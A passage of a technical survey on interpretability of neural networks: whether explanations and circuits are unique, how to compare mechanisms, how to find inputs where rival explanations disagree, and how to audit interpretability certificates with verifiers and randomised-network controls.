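Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to non-identifiability, which is that an explanation may not need to be the only valid one if it predicts what a network will do and helps people control it. Wu and colleagues used a similar argument in 2024 to defend distributed alignment search, after Makelov and colleagues warned that such interventions can activate pathways that are normally dormant.

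The reply works well if the user only needs to predict outputs, since either account of X will do. It works less well if the user needs to control the network, because an explanation that supports one kind of intervention can fail for another.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides a test, using two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. One hypothesis is that the model stores a carry variable, which is 1 when the ones digits add up to more than 9. If so, swapping the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations of the activation space could not locate such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found a two-dimensional subspace where swaps had the predicted effect in many cases.

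The researchers then removed the subspace, the supposed carry variable, from the model. Its accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.1% on average. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use the subspace, but not proof, because other components can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

A swap can produce the predicted answer even when the model doesn't use the coordinate that tracks the carry. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a coordinate d is 1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without, but has no effect on the answer. Another coordinate, t, is 0 on all these inputs, but setting it to 1 would raise the answer by ten. The same two values can be written as u = d + t and v = d − t. A sum without a carry then has u = v = −1, and a sum with a carry has u = v = 1. Copying u from a sum with a carry into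 one without gives u = 1 and v = −1, which converts back to d = 0 and t = 1. Because t is now 1, the answer rises by ten, as the carry hypothesis predicts.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature and prove that linear maps can find such features under fairly general conditions. They also trained a map that let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia-1B preferred a singular or plural verb. English has no such rule, so there is no reason to expect a competent model to implement one.

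Whether the pragmatic reply passes this test depends on the goal. The subspace is useful to someone who only wants to raise or lower an answer by ten, but the carry hypothesis wrongly predicts what will break when they remove the subspace. A claim that an explanation supports control therefore needs to name the interventions it covers, ideally including removal.

### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

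Non-identifiability also makes it difficult to tell whether two networks use the same mechanism, since each may have thousands of valid explanations. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to answer this question without describing either mechanism. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every such network, so their algorithm, Congruity, uses samples:

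1. Make two variants of each network by changing components that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Run all the variants on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
3. Measure the distance between two variants by how badly a linear function of one's activations predicts the other's, in both directions.
4. Take one variant of the first network. Score 1 if it is at least as close to its sibling, the other variant of the same network, as to a variant of the second network, and 0 otherwise. Then do the same for a variant of the second network.
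5. Repeat these steps n times and add up the 2n scores to get S. The result is 1 − |S/n − 1|.

If the two networks' variants are thoroughly mixed, the sibling is closer in about half of the comparisons, so S is close to n and congruity is close to 1. If the sibling is always closer, S is 2n and congruity is 0. With n = 10, if the sibling is closer in 15 of the 20 comparisons, congruity is 0.5.

Sun and Toneva first tested the algorithm where they knew the right answer. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six methods by hand. Four of them sort the list first, and one of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, for example by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checking whether any two counts are equal. They built a transformer for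 each method, then trained 100 implementations of each, varying the number of layers and attention heads. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate.

Congruity was high between implementations of the same method and much lower between different methods. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting methods and 0.01 between the sorting methods and the other two. The algorithm therefore distinguished networks with nearly the same outputs, and its scores reflected how similar their methods were.

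The next test had the models complete sentences with the right name. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit, while Pythia models of different sizes share another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model and compared them on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. They could not fully explain the exceptions, such as a higher score between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium.

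The language model result is weaker evidence than the list result. Models in the same family share a circuit, but they also share much of their architecture and training data, and any of these could make their activations similar. This objection applies less to the list experiment because it varied the architecture within each method.

A certificate that cites a congruity score should describe how the analyst made the variants, because the score depends on them. If the changes in step 1 are very small, a network's variants will be almost identical, and so closer to each other than to any separately trained network. Congruity will then be near 0 even if the two networks share a mechanism. If the changes affect components that the mechanism uses, the variants no longer implement it.

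Sun and Toneva prove bounds that relate the distance between activations to the distance between sets of implementations. The bounds assume that the networks' outputs on the task are close and that each layer's activations are approximately linearly related to the output. They also assume that activations change smoothly with the underlying circuit and reveal every component used to compare implementations. These assumptions exclude mechanisms that networks encode in strongly non-linear ways, at least with the linear distance that Sun and Toneva use. The bounds also become loose when an interpretation is so general that very different networks implement it. A high score doesn't identify the shared mechanism, so someone still has to interpret at least one of the networks.

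### When open models stand in for closed ones

Measuring congruity requires access to activations, which companies usually don't provide for closed language models. Researchers often study open models instead and hope their findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how far this hope is justified for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They call the open model a surrogate, although it is a separately trained language model and not a simplified copy.

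Their main dataset was BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they computed a model's log-odds, the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation, r², between two models' log-odds. For attribution fidelity, they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and correlated the resulting changes in log-odds. Across all pairs of models, the medians were:

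| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Across all the questions, the models agree more about answers than about which sentences matter (attribution fidelity). Much of the agreement about answers comes from both models separating true from false, which pushes their log-odds into two clusters. Within either cluster, this source of correlation disappears. When both models are right, attribution fidelity is the higher of the two. Which kind of agreement is higher therefore depends on which questions the regime includes.

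Fidelity also depends on whether the claim is about predictions or attributions. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, median attribution fidelity fell to 0.168, while prediction fidelity remained at about 0.72. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, prediction fidelity was only 0.224 and attribution fidelity 0.152. These scores also don't establish agreement within a tolerance, because r² can be 1 even if one model's log-odds are always ten times the other's or have the opposite sign.

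Similar internal measurements poorly predicted which parts of the prompt affected the answer. Among the open models, the median r² for average attention to each part of the prompt was 0.904, but one model's attention predicted the effect of deletions on another with a median r² of 0.002. Even perfect attribution fidelity would not identify the mechanism, because deletions only change the input. For example, both accounts of X predict the same result when x1 is set to 0.

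A more limited claim can still be useful. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to identify which sentence in a passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the third of prompts where one segment supported the answer most strongly, Qwen chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple word-overlap method and 29% for chance. On the remaining prompts, it chose correctly 47% of the time. The study left out the GPT-5 and Claude families because they provide no log-probabilities, so an outside analyst can't use this method to check whether findings about open models apply to those families.

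## Showing that the two differ outside the tested inputs

The limited reading of "only" requires at least one input outside the regime on which the two explanations disagree. Before searching for one, an analyst can work out what the result inside the regime implies about other inputs, because some shifts away from the regime leave little room for disagreement.

### What the inside result implies elsewhere

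Suppose two surrogates disagree on 1% of last year's loan applications, and the bank expects a different mix of applicants next year. The disagreement rate is the total probability of the applications on which the surrogates disagree. If no application becomes more than w times as likely as before, that total grows by a factor of at most w. With w = 5, the disagreement rate next year is at most 5%.

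For example, self-employed people might make up 10% of applicants last year and 50% next year, with no change within either group. Then w is 5, and the disagreement rate reaches 5% only if every disagreement last year involved a self-employed applicant. If the surrogates disagreed equally often in both groups, the rate stays at 1%. An analyst who records the rate for each group can calculate the new rate instead of bounding it.

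A shift can reach the bound even if it changes the probability of every event only slightly. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, considers an explanation that is systematically wrong in some region, where its average loss exceeds the true model's by δ. Moving a share λ of the probability into that region changes the probability of any event by at most λ. If the two average losses differed by at most ε₀ before the shift, the explanation's excess loss afterward is at least λδ − ε₀. In the same way, moving about 4% of the probability onto the applications where the surrogates disagree raises the disagreement rate from 1% to 5% and makes each of those applications five times as likely.

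Domain adaptation, the study of models that people train on one distribution and use on another, offers a different bound. Let P be the old distribution, Q the new one, and H a family of functions that contains both A and B. Write d_P(g, h) for the average difference between two functions g and h under P. The discrepancy between P and Q is the largest value of |d_P(g, h) − d_Q(g, h)| over all pairs in H. Since A and B are one of those pairs,

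d_Q(A, B) ≤ d_P(A, B) + discrepancy.

The bound is most useful for a simple family. Suppose each surrogate approves an applicant when s exceeds some threshold, so two surrogates disagree exactly when s lies between their thresholds. If s was uniform between 0 and 1 last year and will be uniform between 0.2 and 1.2 next year, the probability of any interval changes by at most 0.2. A disagreement rate of 1% can therefore rise to at most 21%. The w-fold bound does not apply here because s can exceed 1 next year but could not last year, so no finite w is large enough.

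Neither bound can establish agreement on inputs that had zero probability under the old distribution. Suppose an analyst tested A and B on the square from 0 to 0.5, where they always agree, and the new inputs are uniform on the square from 0 to 1. Three quarters of the new inputs lie outside the old square, so w is infinite. The average difference rises from 0 to 1/6, so any family that contains A and B has a discrepancy of at least 1/6. More generally, if a family contains two functions that match on the old inputs and differ on the new ones, its discrepancy is at least their average difference on the new inputs. A family without such pairs would give a better bound. For example, two linear functions that agree on the old square agree everywhere. But the analyst would have to know that both functions are linear, which the test results alone don't show.

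An analyst can put an upper bound on the new disagreement rate by counting every uncovered input as a disagreement. The bound is w times the old rate, with w taken over the covered inputs, plus the share of new inputs that the old distribution did not cover. For A and B, the bound is 75%, while the true rate is 50%.

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) includes a similar penalty in a certificate for sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained models that rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features. The certificate bounds a language model's average loss by running the model on the rewritten activations. One term in the bound is the probability that a new input needs a feature absent from the calibration data, multiplied by the largest possible difference in loss. The analyst estimates this probability on held-out text from the same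 distribution, so a different kind of text requires a new estimate.

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) use unlabelled text from the new distribution to measure the distance between the directions that a network's activations mainly lie along and the directions that the explanation covers. They prove upper and lower bounds on how much extra activation the explanation misses, both proportional to the square of this distance.

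An explanation that misses less of the activation is not necessarily more faithful. In a test on GPT-2 small, Lim and colleagues rotated the explanation's directions until the distance was zero. A fidelity score, based on how much removing the most important features lowers the output, dropped from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting the directions after the rotation raised the score to 0.96 but also brought back part of the distance.

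### Ways to search for a witness

Planned shifts, in which the analyst lists the assumptions that define the regime and breaks them one at a time, are the most informative place to start. For A and B on the square from 0 to 0.5, one assumption is that neither input is negative. Breaking it at (−0.4, 0.2) leaves the difference at 0. Another assumption is that neither input exceeds 0.5. Breaking it at (0.9, 0.05) also leaves the difference at 0, but at (0.7, 0.7), where the sum s also exceeds 1, the difference is 0.4. Comparing these last two inputs suggests that the difference depends on the sum rather than the size of a single input.

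*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) applies this approach to a circuit for making verbs agree with their subjects. On the original sentence template, the circuit scored 83% on a test of whether it is sufficient for the behaviour. It scored between 81% and 88% under most planned changes to the sentences, but not when an adverb was added after the object. This exception suggests that the circuit's last components work only directly after a noun phrase. A random mixture of changes would have been much less likely to reveal this.

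Gradient search maximises the difference |A(x) − B(x)| by repeatedly moving the input in the direction that increases it fastest. From (0.6, 0.6), where the difference is 0.2 and its gradient is (1, 1), the search moves to the edge of the allowed domain. From (0.3, 0.3) it never moves, because the difference is 0 at all nearby points and its gradient is therefore 0. Starting inside the regime is a poor choice when A and B agree exactly there.

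The analyst can start from points outside the tested inputs, or temporarily replace ReLU with a smooth approximation such as softplus. With a moderately smooth version, (1/5)·ln(1 + e^(5(s − 1))), the gradient at (0.3, 0.3) is about (0.12, 0.12), which is large enough to start gradient ascent. The analyst must then check any result on the original functions. Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so a search over prompts usually swaps words and keeps the swaps that increase the difference.

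Differential testing comes from software engineering, where programmers compare two compilers by running them on the same programs and investigating any difference in the results. The method doesn't need gradients or known correct answers. A bank could take real applications, double the income or set the length of employment to zero, and run both surrogates on each altered copy.

The analyst can also use a verifier to try to prove agreement on a region larger than the regime. If agreement inside the regime is already proved, any counterexample to the wider claim must lie outside it and is therefore a witness. For example, with a regime from 0 to 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1, the verifier checked the square from 0 to 0.6 and found the counterexample (0.6, 0.6). If the verifier proves the wider claim, the analyst can enlarge the regime.

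These methods fit together in a short procedure:

1. Fix the tolerance, the domain to search and the budget before running anything.
2. Break each assumption of the regime separately, and run both explanations on the resulting inputs.
3. Start gradient searches or mutations from the inputs with the largest differences, and from random points outside the regime.
4. Give a verifier the parts of the domain that remain, if it can handle both explanations.
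5. Rerun both explanations on each candidate. Check that it lies outside the regime and that the difference exceeds the tolerance by more than rounding error could explain.
6. Stop at the first confirmed witness, when the verifier has proved agreement on the whole domain, or when the budget runs out.

If the budget runs out before a witness is found, the certificate can support only the open reading. A confirmed witness, like a proof, needs no correction for the number of attempts. Methods with random components, such as LIME, can give different explanations when run twice on the same input, so the analyst should check that the gap between two methods is larger than the gap between two runs of one method.

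### Brackets and computer code

In work first released in 2023, Friedman and colleagues tested whether simplified versions of a network still match it on inputs chosen to be unfamiliar. They trained small transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The first layer of the trained models seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second seemed to attend to the most recent unmatched bracket at the right depth.

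The test sets changed different properties of the strings:

| Test set | What is new | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | The types of bracket, but not the pattern of opening and closing | Perfect |
| Unseen structures (separate sets for short and long strings) | The pattern of opening and closing | Nearly perfect |
| Unseen depths | Nesting deeper than in training | About 75% |

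Attention compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier one. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. The first uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions along which these vectors vary most, and keeps only a few of those directions. The second sorts the vectors into clusters and replaces each vector with the centre of its cluster. The third, one-hot attention, leaves the vectors unchanged and gives all the attention to the highest-scoring position. Only the first two depend on data, and the researchers fitted both to 1,000 training strings.

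Four of the 32 dimensions were enough to preserve nearly all of the network's predictions on seen structures. On unseen structures, the four-dimensional version's predictions often differed from the network's, which were still nearly perfect. Clustering produced the same pattern. Anyone who judged the network by either simplification would have underestimated how well it generalises.

One-hot attention matched the network on every test set except the one with unseen depths, where it was slightly more accurate than the network. A user who relied on it would have overestimated the network's accuracy at those depths.

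Friedman and colleagues compared each simplification only with the network, but their results imply that two of the simplifications agreed less often on unseen structures than on seen ones. The four-dimensional version and one-hot attention both matched the network on seen structures, so they must have matched each other on most of those strings. On unseen structures, only one-hot attention still matched the network, so the two must often have made different predictions.

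The simplified attention failed because the strongest directions in the training data captured whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but represented the exact depth less precisely. This was precise enough for familiar strings, but when the attention missed the right position, it tended to land an even number of positions away. At depths 11 and 12, an eight-dimensional version also failed in some cases that the full network handled. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplifications to more varied data might reduce such gaps, but only partly, because a feature can matter for generalisation and still account for little of the variation.

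They then trained larger transformers, with four layers of four attention heads, to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time with SVD and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, among the characters that the original network predicted correctly. The predictions matched more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, and the difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification. Unlike in the bracket strings, deeper nesting in Java functions produced no discernible gap, possibly because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

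The gap was larger for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. Simplifying one head to 16 dimensions reduced matching predictions on repeated words to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. This head seems to copy text that followed an earlier occurrence of the same word, which requires finding one exact position. Averaging over all characters would have hidden most of the gap.

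The models were small, and the researchers never simplified a whole circuit at once. If they had, errors in several heads could have added up to a larger gap or partly canceled.

### The same question in larger models

The clearest parallel in a larger model comes from Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for one circuit using only addition problems and for another using an equal mixture of addition and entity binding. Entity binding means recalling which object is in which box. They scored each circuit so that 1 means it matches the full model on average and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component patched:

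| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Mixture of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two circuits have the same average score on addition, but on entity binding their scores differ because one of them fails completely. This difference proves that their outputs differ on at least one entity-binding prompt. The circuits could still disagree on individual addition problems despite their equal averages.

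Rai and colleagues also made variants of single tasks by changing one property at a time, such as the number of people in a sentence or the position of the object to recall. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, allowing for sampling noise. Across 136 pairs of variants in three models, both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. In most pairs, therefore, the two circuits performed about equally well on one variant but not on the other, at least on average. In one series of variants for Qwen 2.5 7B, the score of a circuit for recalling the first object in a list fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth.

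Comparing the circuits' components would not have predicted this well. The median overlap in connections was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording an instruction changes a circuit about as much as drawing a new sample of data does, but this result concerns which components a search selects, and the circuits' outputs could still diverge. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that different prompt templates trigger different circuits for the same task and that, because the possible templates are practically unlimited, it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task.

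Some circuits do remain relevant on new data. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that removing a circuit for answering questions from a given text also greatly reduced accuracy on other question-answering datasets, and reduced it more than removing a random circuit did. This shows that the circuit's components still matter on those datasets, but it doesn't show that the circuit alone reproduces the network's answers.

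A circuit can also help locate witnesses. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), models almost always failed arithmetic problems written in words when they did not engage the circuit they used for the numerical versions, though engaging it did not guarantee success. Inputs that leave a circuit inactive are a sensible place to test it against a rival explanation, because the network must be doing something else on them.

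### Worst-case inputs for circuits

A search for witnesses can also uncover counterexamples inside the regime. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits on inputs from each circuit's own task. One circuit supplies the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, one completes a range of years, and one predicts the next parameter in a description of a Python function. The researchers patched everything outside each circuit with activations from a second input, the patch input. They paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 patch inputs, for a million pairs per circuit.

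They measured the difference between the circuit's predictions and the network's by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and has no upper limit. In the main test, any input could supply the patch for any other. In a second test, the inputs in each pair matched in the same way as in the circuits' original datasets. For example, paired inputs for names had to have the same place and object.

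| Circuit | Any patch: mean | Any patch: 99th percentile | Any patch: largest | Matched patches: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The worst pair for names used the input "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The network predicted "Tiffany", while the circuit's first choice was "them". For the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one patch input, a function with a parameter named "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the word did not occur in the input it was completing. The circuit for years did much better, matching the network's first choice in all ten of its worst cases.

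uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the circuit for names lacks components that become active in romantic contexts, because many of its worst inputs mention a kiss or a necklace. The ten worst pairs give this idea only modest support. Six mention one of those objects, but they come from just three different sentences, and the other four all involve a basketball.

### Does an impossible input count?

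The table also shows how much the results depend on which inputs and patches an analyst allows. For names, the mean divergence is almost nine times as large when any input can supply the patch. Whether the extra failures count against the circuit depends on whether a witness must be a case that could occur in use.

One view is that the two explanations must differ on an input the network could meet in use. People use explanations to predict what a network will do on such inputs, and it doesn't matter to a bank if two surrogates disagree about an applicant with a negative age. Counting unrealistic inputs would also make the limited reading almost trivial, because two different formulas nearly always differ somewhere. Patches can also create a state that no input produces, as in the XOR network, and the network's behaviour in that state may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

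On the other view, a witness tests what the explanation implies, which is often more than its users need. This is how uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend their unrestricted patches. According to the published account of the circuit for names, the mechanism does not depend on the place or the object, so taking those details from another sentence should make no difference. They add that the task does not require the missing information and that all the inputs still follow the task's template. They also argue that optimisation and deliberate attacks can reach edge cases that rarely arise in ordinary use. For example, an applicant who knows how a bank's model works might well submit an unusual combination of figures.

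Both views are right, but about different claims. Any input on which the explanations differ, however strange, proves that they are different functions, but not that the difference will ever affect a user. The analyst can settle much of the dispute in advance by fixing the search domain (step 1 of the procedure) and justifying it by the intended use. If a surrogate will be used only to predict decisions on real applications, the domain should exclude impossible applicants. If a circuit will be used to edit a network, the domain should include patched states.

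It also helps to look for a witness that is harder to dispute. With matched patches, the worst cases for the names and Python parameters circuits were still about 15 and 10 standard deviations above the mean. The worst inputs for the names circuit were ordinary sentences on which the network gave the right answer and the circuit did not. The doubts about these two circuits therefore don't depend on accepting the unrestricted patches.

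### When the search finds nothing

A failed search is evidence only about the inputs it could reach and the differences it could detect. A gradient search for differences between A and B fails from every starting point where s is below 1, so repeating it from more of those points adds no evidence. Random sampling supports the binomial bound on the disagreement rate only for the distribution the samples were drawn from, and the bound never reaches zero.

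The true maximum difference can also exceed the largest difference in a sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that, with 1,049 independent samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as large as the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. No number of samples gives a similar guarantee for the true maximum, unless something else limits how rare or how sharp the exceptions can be. Their million pairs also provide less information than a million independent samples would, because each input occurs in 1,000 pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso cautiously suggest treating the pairs as 1,000 independent samples.

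An analyst can measure how sensitive a search is by planting a difference and checking how often the search finds it. For example, the surrogate A − ReLU(s − 1.9) differs from A only in a corner covering 0.5% of the square from 0 to 1. A search that draws 500 random points misses this corner about 8% of the time, and a gradient search misses it whenever every starting point lies outside the corner. If a search reliably finds planted differences, finding no real one is some evidence against differences of similar size and shape, but it is little evidence if the search often misses the planted ones. Showing that the two explanations agree across the whole domain requires a proof, either by algebra or with a verifier.

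## Auditing a finished certificate

A certificate lets someone rely on an analysis they did not carry out. An auditor must therefore be able to tell exactly what the analyst claims, repeat the important steps and recognise when the claim no longer applies.

### What a certificate contains

The claim needs exact versions of the network and both explanations, the object compared, the distance, the tolerance and the regime. Its support consists of the kind of evidence, the error probability, any witnesses and the effort spent looking for them. A full certificate for surrogates A and B could look like this:

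| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Network | N = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s = x1 + x2; version 1 |
| Explanations | A = s and B = s − ReLU(s − 1); version 1 of each |
| Origin | Both analysts worked from data without negative sums, and A and B share the term s |
| Object compared | Numerical outputs |
| Distance and tolerance | Absolute difference; 0 |
| Regime | Every input with x1 and x2 both from 0 to 0.5 |
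| Number format | Double precision, adding x1 and x2 first |
| Evidence | Proof: s is at most 1, so ReLU(s − 1) is 0 and A = B = s. Rounding can't push the computed sum above 1, because the format represents 1 exactly |
| Error probability | 0, barring a mistake in the proof |
| Fidelity | A and B both equal N throughout the regime, by the same algebra |
| Witness | (0.7, 0.7), where A gives 1.4 and B gives 1 |
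| Search effort | Three planned shifts: no difference at (−0.4, 0.2) or (0.9, 0.05), then the witness |
| Reading of "only" | Limited: the surrogates differ somewhere outside the regime |

If the analyst replaced the proof with 300 random draws on which A and B agreed, the analyst could claim only that A and B disagree on at most 1% of the square, with an error probability of 5%.

A version number doesn't prove which network file someone tested. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) builds a surrogate for each block of layers in a language model and identifies files by their cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that in practice change whenever a file does. Its certificate lists the model, the prompts, the thresholds, the measured errors and the hashes. Anyone can use a small program to check the hashes and recompute the errors.

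Recomputing the errors confirms that the certificate is accurate, but not that the explanation is informative. In Andric's experiments, each surrogate copied its block's architecture and weights, so the errors came only from numerical differences between two implementations. Close agreement was therefore unsurprising, which is why the table has an entry for the origin of the explanations.

### The auditor's checks

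The auditor first reruns the reported examples with the named files and software. The certificate fails this check if the auditor can't reproduce a result. For inputs near the edge of the regime, the auditor needs to apply the boundary exactly. If the auditor allows a slack of 0.01 on the inputs in the certificate above, (0.505, 0.505) counts as inside the regime. A and B differ by 0.01 there, so a true claim appears false.

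*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the same problem in an annual contest between verifiers. Earlier editions tolerated small violations of a problem's constraints, so a proof and a counterexample could in principle both count as correct. The 2026 organisers ran every reported counterexample in a fixed software environment and required its input to satisfy the constraints exactly. They did not penalise a counterexample that worked only with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs, but they did not let it override another tool's proof.

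Next, the auditor looks for inputs that the analyst used both to tune the explanations and to test them. Two flexible surrogates that pass through the same 50 network outputs agree at those 50 inputs, even if they differ elsewhere. Signs of this reuse are identical or nearly identical rows in the tuning and test datasets, and agreement that drops on a fresh sample. Andric remeasured several blocks on ten new prompts. In the three blocks reported in detail, the share of tokens reproduced within the tolerance changed by at most one percentage point, but copied weights leave little room for overfitting in the first place.

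The third check is whether the distance is too coarse to show differences. The auditor can deliberately damage one explanation and repeat the comparison. If the damaged version still passes, the distance is too coarse to support a claim about outputs. For example, changing the threshold in B from 1 to 0.6 makes its output differ from A's by up to 0.4 inside the regime, but the predicted classes still match everywhere, so a comparison of classes would not detect the change.

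A circuit search selects individual connections between components, but many studies then test the circuit with every outgoing connection of the components where the selected ones start. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Under this test, two circuits whose connections start from the same components would get identical results, even if they had no connection in common.

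The regime must also be defined so that someone can tell whether an input belongs to it without knowing whether the explanations agree on that input. Defining it as "all inputs on which A and B differ by at most 0.1" makes the claim true by definition. A boundary just short of the first known disagreement and exclusions without a stated reason are less obvious signs of this problem. A regime based on the network's confidence is acceptable, because the auditor can compute the confidence without running either explanation. If the analyst chose the regime after seeing test results, the error probability should include the correction for multiple testing.

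If the evidence came from a verifier, the proved, refuted and undecided parts must add up to the whole regime. A common sign of failure is a percentage that leaves out the undecided parts. On the digit benchmark, for example, VeryDiff proved 50% of all the claims but 85% of those it decided. "No counterexample found" is another warning sign. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for a timeout or an "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer.

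A reported proof can be wrong because verifiers have bugs. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recall in *SoundnessBench* that one tool in the 2023 competition reported proofs for an entire benchmark, and that these proofs were later found to be unsound. To test verifiers, they trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. The training made each network wrong at the planted inputs and robust nearly everywhere else, so that ordinary searches would miss the counterexamples. Several leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, claimed to prove properties that the planted counterexamples showed to be false. An auditor can check whether the verifier version used for the certificate passes such a test.

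Lastly, the auditor compares the regime with the inputs people use the explanations for. If 300 of last month's 1,000 inputs have a coordinate above 0.5, the certificate for A and B is still valid but covers only 70% of the month's inputs.

### Running the procedure on a network with nothing to explain

A certificate can pass all these checks even if the explanations reflect nothing that the network learned. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar control for neural networks. The analyst runs the whole procedure on a network that can't contain the mechanism, such as one with the same architecture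 and random weights, and checks whether the procedure still succeeds.

This can be set up as a hypothesis test. Let T be a measure of success, such as the share of held-out inputs on which two circuits agree. The analyst computes T for the real network, then repeats every step, including tuning and selection, on K randomised networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least T) / (K + 1).

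Suppose the circuits agree on 97% of inputs, and 3 of 20 randomised networks do at least as well. Then p is (3 + 1)/(20 + 1), or about 0.19, so the result can't be distinguished from what the procedure finds in randomised networks. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of randomised networks. With 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

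*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, the simple models that read information from activations. In the language model BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer but were never statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the vectors that represent individual words, and it remains after those vectors pass through random layers.

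The control can also support a finding. Probes on Pythia-160m predicted the locations of places from their names. Probes on the word vectors alone reached an R² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 when the vectors were passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training had contributed to the result.

Results for other methods are mixed. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders often received similar scores on trained and random models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a control that mostly passed, in which a search for 175 features found none in two models with random weights and 11 in a third.

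As a control, an analyst can randomise all the network's weights, randomise a single block, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained network. Each rules out a different alternative, so the certificate should name the control used.

For a certificate of agreement, the control compares the real network with randomised ones to show where the agreement comes from. Gradient × input and ε-LRP agree in every pure ReLU network, including random ones, so every randomised network scores as high as the real one and p is 1. The certificate is still true, but the agreement follows from the definitions of the two methods and is not evidence of what the network learned.

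A procedure that never reports success would also pass this control, so the auditor needs a case where the procedure should succeed. Bayat Makou and colleagues created such a case for their procedure, which was meant to detect differences between circuits. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, they first confirmed by direct ablation that the rules relied on different components, and their procedure then detected the difference.

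### Whether another analyst would reach the same conclusion

The auditor may also want to know what a second competent analyst would have concluded about the same network. Mahale's preprint *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) measured this for GPT-2 small on the task of supplying the right name. The motivation was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic.

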